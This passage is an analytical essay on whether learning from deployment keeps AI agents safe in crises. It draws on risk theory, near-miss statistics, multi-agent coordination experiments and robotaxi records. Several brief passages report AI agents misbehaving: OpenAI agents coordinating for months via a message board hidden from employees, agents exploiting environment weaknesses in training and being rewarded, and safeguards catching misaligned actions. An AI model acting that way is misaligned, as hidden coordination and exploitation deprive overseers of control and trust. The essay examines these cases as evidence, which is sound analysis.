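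Developers who have seen no floods can't learn from deployment how much harm a minute's delay does, but they can make waiting less harmful. From the first flood warning, the farmers' agents could continuously report who is in the fields, so that the gate agent already has this information when it needs to act. The gate agent may also have a less drastic option, such as opening the gate a quarter of the way. That might flood only the lowest fields, which the city can pay for, and give the agent another half hour to find out whether anyone is still in the others.

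## The view that trial and error builds general resilience

When farmers' agents start reporting who is in the fields at the first flood warning, they are guarding against a danger someone has already foreseen. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies spend too much on precautions like this and too little on the ability to recover from unforeseen dangers. Many people who trust deployment to make AI safe reason similarly.

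### Wildavsky's case

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky compares anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them how to recover. Trial and error builds resilience because people who make many small mistakes get better at noticing and repairing them. He criticizes "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm.

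Wildavsky (1979) had already attacked this demand in *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of a new technology are seldom reliable, and people remove the faults as they gain experience. Fewer trials give people fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain.

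People who try to anticipate dangers also have to choose which ones to prepare for, and they can imagine far more than will occur. Suppose engineers list 100 ways routing agents might fail in a crisis, and can afford to prepare for ten. If they can't tell which are likely, they have a 10% chance of preparing for the one that happens. The same money could buy better logs, a team on call and a direct line to the other firms' engineers, which would help with all 100 failures and with others missing from the list. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, count organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication among these general resources.

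Wealth matters a great deal in this account. According to the essay *Carrying the Fire*, Wildavsky compares the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year, which killed far more. But the comparison doesn't clearly favour resilience, because Los Angeles had building codes, which are a form of anticipation.

Precautions can cause failures. Wildavsky and Nichols, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, warn that the safety systems in a nuclear plant may interfere with one another. The AWS outage is a good example of this problem, because Amazon ran extra Enactors in case one failed, and two of them together deleted the database's address.

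Wildavsky also borrows from the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations in harsh, changeable climates withstood extremes better than populations in mild, steady ones. Under Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", a society similarly stays stable as a whole because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, one delivery firm's agents might jam a side street, and the other firms would learn from it while the city kept functioning.

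All this challenges the premise that developers can't rely on routine competence to carry over to a crisis. An agent's own skill may not carry over, but its developers have been learning too. After fixing hundreds of date errors and similar faults, they have message logs, a quick way to withdraw a bad version, and contacts at other companies. Those would be useful in a flood even if everything the agents had learned were useless. Within an hour, AWS's engineers found the source of an outage they had not foreseen. But people can use these resources only if the harm is slow enough for them to step in, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

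### When Wildavsky would anticipate

According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of the book, Wildavsky prefers anticipation to resilience when people can both predict what will change and know what to do about it.

| | People know what to do | People don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **They can predict the danger** | Anticipation | Mostly resilience |
| **They can't predict the danger** | Mostly resilience | Resilience |

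The flood belongs in the top-left cell. Nobody knows when it will happen, but rivers do flood and close bridges, and a rule that spreads vehicles over the bridges still open would help, so by Wildavsky's own test the city should prepare for it. The AWS outage and many first meetings between agents belong in the bottom row, where his argument is much stronger.

He also made an exception for severe dangers. In his 1979 letter, he recommended guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they occur. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) consider a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe. They write that it would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from.

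Short thinks Wildavsky still goes too far. Backups divide a risk only if they fail independently, a condition that Wildavsky mentions in passing and that agents sharing a model or a traffic feed may not meet. Wildavsky also adds up benefits and harms across society but says little about who bears them. When an ambulance gets stuck, the patient inside is harmed and other people benefit from the lesson. Some resilience also depends on anticipation, as when governments set up the monitoring that lets doctors respond to new diseases.

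The hardest case for this view is a danger that is both unfamiliar and catastrophic. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, recommends anticipating the dangers of familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, and building a general capacity to respond to the dangers of unfamiliar ones. But that capacity is little use against a disaster that destroys it. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, uses AI as an example of a threat where making the event less likely may work better than building resilience.

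### Learning by releasing AI systems

Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, applies Wildavsky's argument to AI policy and warns lawmakers against trying to settle every hypothetical worst case in advance. OpenAI's version of this approach is "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. In a 2025 post, the company described the development of AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks as a continuous evolution rather than a sudden leap. Continuity would support the argument because lessons from one system are more likely to apply to the next if the two are similar.

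Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to that post. He thought it tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard would reverse trial without error, because the people who want to wait would have to prove their case.

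Since its 2026 incidents, OpenAI has continued to present use of its models as a way to learn, but with more control over that use. In July it restored limited internal access to a model that works for long periods on open-ended tasks, after pausing its use over safety failures. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitored use inside the company had revealed behaviour that tests before deployment missed. In a statement quoted by *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, OpenAI said that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is good evidence that use can reveal problems that tests miss, but several weeks without serious circumvention is a short record.

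The Hugging Face attack shows how such learning can fail. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, keeping its largest planned run on hold, and holding back other work until it met a tougher security standard. These measures added what Wildavsky calls anticipation to the company's trial and error.

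In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can still learn from earlier failures. He expects developers to train AI continuously as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so no system has to leap from weak to powerful. He also expects early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects. And he thinks researchers can study some dangerous behaviour in advance, such as an AI deceiving its developers by acting more aligned than it is.

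Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so their failures may not force them to solve it until too late. He would also like a plan that looks workable on paper before the problem becomes severe. The gradual progress he relied on may also have become less certain. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow take-off, in which world output (his usual measure) doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. This report is second-hand, so it deserves little weight.

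The routing agents face disruptions of many sizes, which is the equivalent here of gradual progress. A burst pipe closes one bridge for a morning and a storm closes two for an hour, long before a flood closes two for days. The developers can learn from the smaller disruptions if the agents fail for the same reasons they would in a flood and someone notices the failures.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

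The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that experience could prepare people for the worst failures of some systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he called a system *interactively complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, and *tightly coupled* if a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. He argued that a system with both properties will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff, and in that sense the accident is normal. More safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

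Other researchers studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. These "high-reliability organisations" do dangerous work with few serious accidents, which the researchers credited to constant training, backups and a habit of taking small errors seriously. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), describes the researchers' shared belief that good design and management can make up for the weaknesses of an organisation's people.

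This research supports learning from small errors, but not trial and error with large ones, such as an explosion on an aircraft carrier. A carrier crew's practice also differs from what AI agents get in deployment, because the crew belongs to one navy and trains together, while the routing agents belong to competing firms and meet new versions of one another every few months. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems in general.

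Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons, a hard case for Perrow because there had been no accidental nuclear war. But Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

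In *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why such organisations can't become perfectly safe. Extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several parts to fail together. Tight coupling lets one failure quickly cause others. And members protect their own interests, which limits what the organisation learns from accidents and near-accidents.

The archives don't settle the dispute. Someone who trusts high-reliability organisations can point out that the officer reached the runway in time. Nobody can work out how likely a war was from a list of close calls. The biggest problem for the case for trial and error is that some of these warnings stayed hidden for decades.

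### What near misses can replace

A near miss can teach the lesson of a disaster without the harm, provided that developers learn it before the disaster comes. Suppose crises occur at an average rate of *λ* a year, and developers recognise near misses at a rate of *w* a year. If both arrive at random, the chance that a recognised near miss comes first is *w*/(*w* + *λ*). The repair then takes *T* years, and the chance of no crisis in that time is e^(−*λT*). The chance that a crisis arrives before the repair is therefore

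1 − e^(−*λT*) × *w*/(*w* + *λ*)

With one flood in five years and a three-month repair, this gives:

| Near misses recognised per year | Chance that a flood comes before the repair |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 68% |

Only recognised near misses count. If the agents have ten near misses a year and their developers recognise one in twenty, the rate is 0.5 a year, and the flood comes before the first recognised near miss almost a third of the time. The formula also holds only if the near miss has the same cause as the disaster and the repair works.

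Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, popularized the assumption that similar accidents have similar causes, however bad the injury, in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for each accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Heinrich thought the severity of an injury depended largely on luck, so a company could prevent the worst accidents by addressing the causes of the common ones.

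Some evidence supports this view. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more of the less serious incidents were more likely to have a death later. Bellamy (2015) examined about 23,000 Dutch workplace accidents and concluded that small accidents can help explain large ones if both involve the same hazard. A fall from a low ladder, for example, may help explain falls from a roof, but it does little to explain gas explosions.

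The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, is the standard counterexample. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. But injuries from slips and falls had little to do with whether a tower would overflow with flammable liquid. Heinrich's ratio is also weak evidence, because his original records are lost and nobody can check it.

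The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose the routing agents have 300 minor failures a year, 290 from misread messages and ten from sending too many vehicles to one bridge. If only the bridge problem can turn into a disaster, developers who eliminate every misread message will cut minor failures by 97% without making a disaster any less likely. Looking for near misses by cause would be more useful. For example, an alert whenever most of the agents choose the same bridge would catch the problem even when traffic is light.

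### How a near miss can teach the wrong lesson

People can also notice a near miss and conclude that the problem is harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation gradually comes to accept something its own rules or designs don't allow. Her main case, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), is the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986.

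Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were meant to hold back hot gas. After several flights, engineers found that the gas had damaged some of the seals, which the design did not allow for. But each shuttle returned safely, and NASA and the rockets' manufacturer came to accept some damage. On the programme's 25th flight, after a very cold night, a seal failed and all seven people on board died. The 24 safe flights before it had ruled out only loss rates above about 12%, by the zero-failure bound. The damaged seals were much stronger evidence about the risk than those safe flights were.

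Experiments suggest that people often reason this way. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people who learned about earlier near misses often became more willing to take a risk, such as driving a simulated Mars rover on despite a possible storm. The participants seem to have counted a lucky escape as a success.

Training can build the same mistake into an AI system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run the agents' intended tools were sometimes missing or broken, and the agents increasingly found and exploited weaknesses in their environment instead. They sometimes received a reward afterwards, which OpenAI says can reinforce such behaviour. Trial and error made these agents more resourceful when their usual tools failed, but in a way nobody wanted. A person reviewing the run might have recognised a near miss in behaviour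 that was rewarded as a success.

### Conditions for relying on trial and error

The case for trial and error is strong when small failures share the causes of large ones, people report failures honestly, there is time to learn, and the losses are bounded. The hotel dates example meets all four conditions, while the other two examples meet only some.

| Condition | AWS outage | Flood |
|---|---|---|
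| Shared causes | Yes: a harmless overwrite would have revealed the same flaw | Perhaps, if the agents also crowd onto one bridge on ordinary days |
| Honest reporting | Hard: such an overwrite would have left little trace | Hard: each firm sees only its own logs |
| Time to learn | Yes, after the outage: AWS switched the programs off | Only if someone recognises a warning before the flood |
| Bounded losses | Mostly: AWS restored the service | No, for patients in the ambulances |

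People report mistakes more readily when a report won't be used to punish them. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and controllers since 1976, and in return the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. The firms behind the routing agents in the example have no such arrangement, and a firm that admits its agents nearly blocked a bridge gives its rivals an advantage. Agents leave logs that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but somebody still has to read them. OpenAI owned all the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and its staff still missed the agents' message board.

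Reporting also has to lead to a fix in time. After two airliners nearly collided over Japan in 2001, investigators learned much about conflicting instructions to pilots, but not soon enough to prevent a collision over Germany the following year.

Developers can influence losses more directly than the other conditions. Wildavsky recommended sampling the unknown in small doses. A firm can do this by starting with a few vehicles in one district, so that an early mistake delays some parcels rather than an ambulance. Exposure is harder to limit once every firm in the city relies on its agents, because all the agents will then face the flood on the same day.

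## Experiments on whether learned coordination carries over

Whatever skill the routing agents bring to the flood, they learned it before release or on ordinary days. Transfer is the carrying over of skill learned in some situations to others not met in learning. An agent may manage some kinds of transfer and fail at others:

- *New partners.* A routing agent that has always dealt with the same two bus companies' agents meets a third company's.
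- *New tasks.* The same agents have to share a tunnel instead of a bridge.
- *Crises.* Two bridges close, ambulances need the other three, the agents have seconds instead of minutes, and the traffic feed is out of date. Stakes, speed and information all change together, and some of the partners may be new as well.

The argument's fourth premise is about crises. Most experiments are about new partners, some add new tasks, and nearly all of them use games.

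### Why self-play fails with strangers

Researchers test agents with new partners using cross-play, in which they train several agents separately and then pair them. If they train 12 agents and pair each with itself and every other agent, they get a grid of 144 scores. The 12 on the diagonal are self-play scores, where each agent plays with the partner it trained with. The average of the other 132 is the cross-play score. If it is much lower than the self-play average, the agents depend on private conventions.

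Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ran this test on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see one another's cards but not their own, and they score up to 25 points by playing cards of five colours in the right order. A player can use a turn to give a hint, such as which of a partner's cards are blue. Agents trained by self-play turn these hints into codes. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the leftmost card.

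Hu and colleagues' 12 self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why self-play works much better in games like chess than in cooperative games. A chess program gains by finding a move that beats its current opponent, so training keeps producing new situations. Once two cooperating agents have found a convention that works, they lose points if either deviates from it, so they stop exploring and never encounter the conventions that other pairs use.

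### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a training method that discourages private codes. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, while the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play pair settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. But two strangers who each pick one of the nine match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out without having met.

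Let *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) be the average score when one player follows strategy *π*₁ and the other follows *π*₂. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂). Other-play looks for the pair with the highest average of

*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))

where *φ* is a random relabelling of things that are interchangeable in the game. In the lever game, *φ* shuffles the nine identical levers. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, so one player's blue may be the other's red, and a code that depends on blue no longer works.

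Hu and colleagues also trained agents to predict whether each card is safe to play or discard, an extra task designed for Hanabi.

| Training method | Average score with own partner | Average score with agents trained apart |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

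Other-play barely reduced the agents' performance with familiar partners. But card prediction alone helped even more than other-play, and much of the best result therefore comes from an exercise that works only in this game.

Twenty people from a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training. A good score with such similar agents is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will play with people.

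Other-play needs a list, made in advance, of which things are interchangeable. Such a list is easy to make for five colours but much harder for the streets of a flooded city. Other-play also can't settle a choice between identical options. Two drivers who must both keep left or both keep right have no distinct option like the 0.9 lever, so under other-play they would each choose at random.

Agents can also avoid private codes by using no conventions, as the simplest agents in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) do. In three-player Hanabi, they scored 20.52 with their own partners and 20.41 with strangers. Other-play agents, which do use conventions, scored 23.98 with their own partners, about three and a half points higher, but 17.36 with strangers, about three points lower. A firm whose agents nearly always deal with partners they know would do better on most days by keeping the conventions, and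 would see the disadvantage only when its agents met a stranger.

In these tests, one team wrote the code for every agent. Two companies would each write their own code, even if they agreed on the method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated this by changing programming details of other-play, such as the number of layers in the network. They used Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers had recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They trained 176 agents from 22 versions of the code and dropped the 11 versions that played poorly even with themselves. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, and separately trained agents from the same version averaged 4.89. The difference was well within the margin of error.

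This is encouraging for companies that agree on a training method, though it covers one method in one game. It doesn't apply to companies that have agreed on nothing, like the makers of two drivers trained on different countries' rules.

### Training with many partners

An agent can also practise with many kinds of partner. In fictitious co-play, developers train a population of self-play agents and save copies from different stages of training, so that the population includes beginners. They then train a new agent to play well with all of them. A related method, E3T, makes the partner's moves partly random and trains the agent to predict its partner's next move.

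Jha and colleagues tested fictitious co-play on a small grid where two agents start on opposite sides and score by standing on different green squares. Two agents trained together by self-play may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and either one then fails with a partner that learned the reverse. Agents trained by fictitious co-play did better with partners they hadn't trained with, but they also failed when the researchers moved the squares and the starting positions. They had learned to adapt to different partners in only one arrangement of the grid.

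Training with varied partners doesn't always help, even when the task stays the same. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents for Hanabi, but this did not produce high cross-play scores.

### Training in many environments

Jha and colleagues propose cross-environment cooperation, which varies the task instead of the partner. Each agent trains only with a copy of itself, but the squares and starting positions change in every game. These agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the original arrangement, which they had not trained on. An agent that responded perfectly to its partner would have scored 0.955. They did about as well on 100 other new arrangements.

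Surprisingly, agents that had never encountered a different partner could adapt to one. A rule like "red goes up" doesn't help much when the squares could be anywhere, so these agents probably had to learn to respond to where their partner was heading.

Cross-environment agents did much worse when there were more ways to succeed. Jha and colleagues added a pair of pink squares, so that the agents could score on either colour as long as both chose the same one. This extra choice cut the agents' score with strangers by more than half, to 0.404 on the original arrangement and 0.446 on new ones. Fictitious co-play did even worse, scoring 0.251 and 0.005.

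The larger test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Most earlier research used the same five kitchens. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 others and trained agents by each method for three billion steps. They excluded the five standard kitchens from the cross-environment training but used them to train agents by the other methods.

Even so, the cross-environment agents had the highest average score in the five standard kitchens when paired with partners they had not trained with. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the agents trained by fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero. They had learned sequences of moves for a particular kitchen, such as going to the third counter from the left, that were useless in other kitchens.

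Jha and colleagues then trained some cross-environment agents for a further 100 million steps in a single standard kitchen. The agents got better with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen and worse in the 100 new ones. Deployment feedback could have the same effect on the routing agents if their developers keep adjusting them to one city's ordinary traffic. Each update would improve the agents' performance on ordinary days but might make it worse on unusual ones.

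Training with both varied partners and varied kitchens worked worse than varying the kitchens alone. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partners to cross-environment training, the score in the standard kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. They think the combination needs larger networks and longer training, because random partners made the learning noisier.

They also recruited 80 people to cook with the agents in the two hardest standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents scored higher than those trained by fictitious co-play but lower than the E3T agents, which had practised in those kitchens. People still preferred the cross-environment agents, which they found least frustrating and bumped into least often.

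The test kitchens were only partly new. The generator reused the walls of the five standard kitchens, sometimes rotated the room by 90 degrees, and moved the equipment and the cooks. The agents had therefore already trained on every floor plan in the test. The rules and rewards also stayed the same.

### Language models among strangers

A language model is trained on text about subjects as varied as kitchens, bridges and floods before it is given a task. If variety in training produces transfer, agents built on these models should coordinate well in unfamiliar situations, but the evidence so far is mixed.

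Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest held in late 2024. Concordia is a program that simulates social situations in text. Agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language, and a "game master", also run by a language model, decides what happens. The contest had five families of scenario:

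- friends choose a pub to meet in, and some pubs close unexpectedly
- fruit merchants haggle over prices
- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play a series of small games

All 25 teams had to use Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. They wrote the software around it, such as its memory and instructions. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested their agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners. The new scenarios belonged to the same five families but differed in time, place and number of players.

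The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did clearly better than a baseline agent. The expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required coordination, negotiation, persuasion or following a convention. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the agents had fitted those scenarios too closely.

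The contest is weak evidence about today's best models, since Gemma 2 is small and now old. Its scenarios also mix shared and competing aims, so agents lost some of the points because their aims conflicted, not because they coordinated badly. Hayler and colleagues' tests avoid both problems, because the agents had the same aims and some ran on 2026 models. In those tests, greater capability didn't reliably help when agents couldn't talk freely.

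### A run on a simulated fund

*Ex Machina*, a recent European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a situation closer to a crisis, in which investors decide whether to pull their money out of a fund. It compares agents that learn by trial and error with agents that run on a language model.

Fifty investors hold one share each, and 30 of them must choose at the same moment between taking out 1 now and staying. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so everyone who leaves makes staying less attractive for the rest. The fund's fundamentals, *θ*, measure how well its investments will do, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *W* investors leave, each one who stays receives

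(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2*θ*

At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves but 0.79 if all 29 others do, so an investor should stay if it expects fewer than 20 of the others to leave, and leave if it expects more. The best choice depends on what the others do when *θ* is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range leaving is always better, and above it staying is always better.

The trial-and-error agents used Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent keeps a running estimate of what each choice is worth. After every round, the agent replaces its estimate for the choice it made with

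0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

It usually makes the choice with the higher estimate but sometimes chooses at random, and these random choices become rarer as training goes on. Training lasted 500,000 rounds.

In the simplest version of the game, these agents coordinated perfectly. They all left when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then added default risk, so that the fund paid 2 per share with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise, before any losses from withdrawals. This didn't change the average payoff, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before.

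| Fundamentals | Better choice | Trial and error, no default risk | Trial and error, with default risk | Language model, with or without default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Leave | All leave | All leave | All leave |
| 0.5 to 0.77 | Depends on the others | All leave below 0.56, all stay above | Nearly all leave | Some leave, some stay |
| Above 0.77 | Stay | All stay | All leave, up to about 0.85 | All stay |

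When there was a risk of default, the trial-and-error agents withdrew from funds so strong that each agent would have earned more on average by staying, whatever the others did.

### The hot-stove effect

Anand and colleagues attribute these runs to the hot-stove effect, in which a learner avoids whatever once hurt it and so never finds out that the lesson was wrong. Denrell and March (2001) named the effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

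At *θ* = 0.8, staying pays 2 in four rounds out of five and nothing in the fifth, as long as everyone stays. An agent could learn to leave as follows:

1. The agent correctly estimates that staying is worth 1.6 and leaving is worth 1, so it stays.
2. The fund defaults five times in a row. Each default cuts the estimate for staying by a tenth, which brings it down to 0.94. The chance of this in any five rounds is only 1 in 3,125, but it will happen many times in 500,000 rounds.
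3. The agent now leaves every time and receives 1. It gets no more information about staying except when it experiments, which it does less and less.
4. The defaults hit everyone who stayed, so the others have left too. If the agent tries staying alone, a good round pays only 1.31 instead of 2. That lifts its estimate to 0.98, which is still below 1.

In the simulations at *θ* = 0.8, the agents first learned to stay, which was the correct choice, but after a long time most of them drifted back to leaving. Agents that gave less weight to each new payoff began to drift later, and the slowest learners were still staying when training ended. A developer who checked before the drift began would have concluded that the agents had learned the right behavior.

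The agents learned better from small losses than from total ones. Anand and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, and lowered the payoff in good rounds to keep the average the same. The point at which the agents stopped running fell by about 0.2, and they no longer ran from funds where staying was always better. This fits Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses.

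### Why the language models split

The language-model investors all used DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each investor was a separate request with the same instructions and no practice rounds. Default risk barely affected their choices, because they calculated the average payoff, and they never withdrew when fundamentals were strong.

When *θ* was between 0.5 and 0.77, the investors failed to agree. At *θ* = 0.55, some stayed because they reasoned that everyone would settle on the outcome that was best for all. Others left because they expected everyone to play safe, gave each choice even odds, or prepared for the worst case. On average, the investors calculated that leaving became better once 13.6 others left, close to the correct figure of 13.3. There was no faulty step for a developer to correct, because the investors had started from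 different assumptions about one another and the instructions gave them no reason to prefer any of these.

Anand and colleagues remedied the problem by giving each investor its own slightly inaccurate reading of *θ* and telling it that the others had different ones. All the investors then reasoned that the others would leave if their readings were below some threshold, and the investors' behaviour closely followed the theory. Their summary of the research, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the private readings as an anchor for expectations.

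The remedy may depend on the problem being well known. Economists have studied this kind of game for decades, and many of the investors recognised it in their reasoning. Agents planning routes during a flood would have no standard solution to recall. The wording of the task also mattered, as fewer agents chose the equivalent of leaving when Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors but kept the same payoffs.

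### From games to a flood

The trial-and-error investors had practised with both strong and weak funds for half a million rounds, and Anand and colleagues tested them on the same funds. The investors had plenty of failures to learn from but drew the wrong lesson. Their failure in the test therefore supports the premise that correction needs failures somebody can understand more than it supports the premise about transfer.

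The other experiments did test transfer, but none of them changed everything that a flood would change.

| Experiment | Partners at the test | Situation at the test | Stakes, speed and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi and Yokai | New | Same game | Same as in training |
| Overcooked | New | New kitchens, same rules | Same as in training |
| Concordia | New | New versions of familiar scenarios | Not raised together on purpose |
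| Fund, language model | Copies of the same model | No practice beforehand | Only information varied |

The results support a limited version of the fourth premise. Agents that had practised in one kitchen scored nothing in another with the same rules, so developers can't assume that skill in a narrow routine will carry over after even a modest change. An emergency such as a flood differs from routine conditions far more than the two kitchens differed from each other.

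The experiments also give some support to learning from deployment, because varied practice carried over even to partners the agents had never met. A company whose routing agents work in 50 cities gives them much more variety than one city could, and its developers can preserve some of the benefit by not tuning each agent too closely to its own streets. But the Overcooked agents trained with moved equipment and were then tested on the same kind of change. Routing agents working in 50 cities on ordinary days would encounter many street plans but few floods.

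Researchers could test this directly by training routing agents on days when one bridge closes at a time, then closing two, delaying the traffic feed, cutting the time for each decision and bringing in another firm's agents. They could then make these changes one at a time to see which breaks the coordination, and compare the results with those of agents that had practised handling floods. If the agents trained only on ordinary days did just as well, that would be strong evidence against the fourth premise.

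## Robotaxi fleets in blackouts, floods and construction zones

Robotaxi fleets have had an unplanned version of this test. Waymo's cars learned mostly from driving on ordinary days, but between December 2025 and November 2026 they encountered a blackout across almost a third of a city, flooded streets and closed freeway lanes.

### Crashes on ordinary streets

The first evidence for learning from deployment is the crash record. Waymo has had few serious crashes, and it counts 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

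The figure for human drivers comes from police crash records in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it upward because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals, though in Waymo's own papers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked the result another way. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) sorted 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 by whether a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 81% for crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own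 figure.

Both results rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that companies file, so they aren't fully independent. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo finds 90% fewer crashes with injuries. Part of the gap may come from the human benchmark, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use.

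A falling crash rate is better evidence than a low one that the cars learned from deployment, because without drunk driving or phone use, the rate might have been low from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Some of the remaining crashes depend on other people. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars run into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers do, but that other drivers run into Waymo's cars only 40% less often.

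All these figures count crashes, so they don't include cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco stopped in large numbers without crashing.

1. *The signals went dark.* A fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to about 30% of the city.
2. *The cars treated dark signals as four-way stops.* Each car was meant to stop and then take its turn, as human drivers should.
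3. *Some cars asked for confirmation.* A remote worker cannot take control of the car, but can tell it which action is safest, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. The car then usually proceeds.
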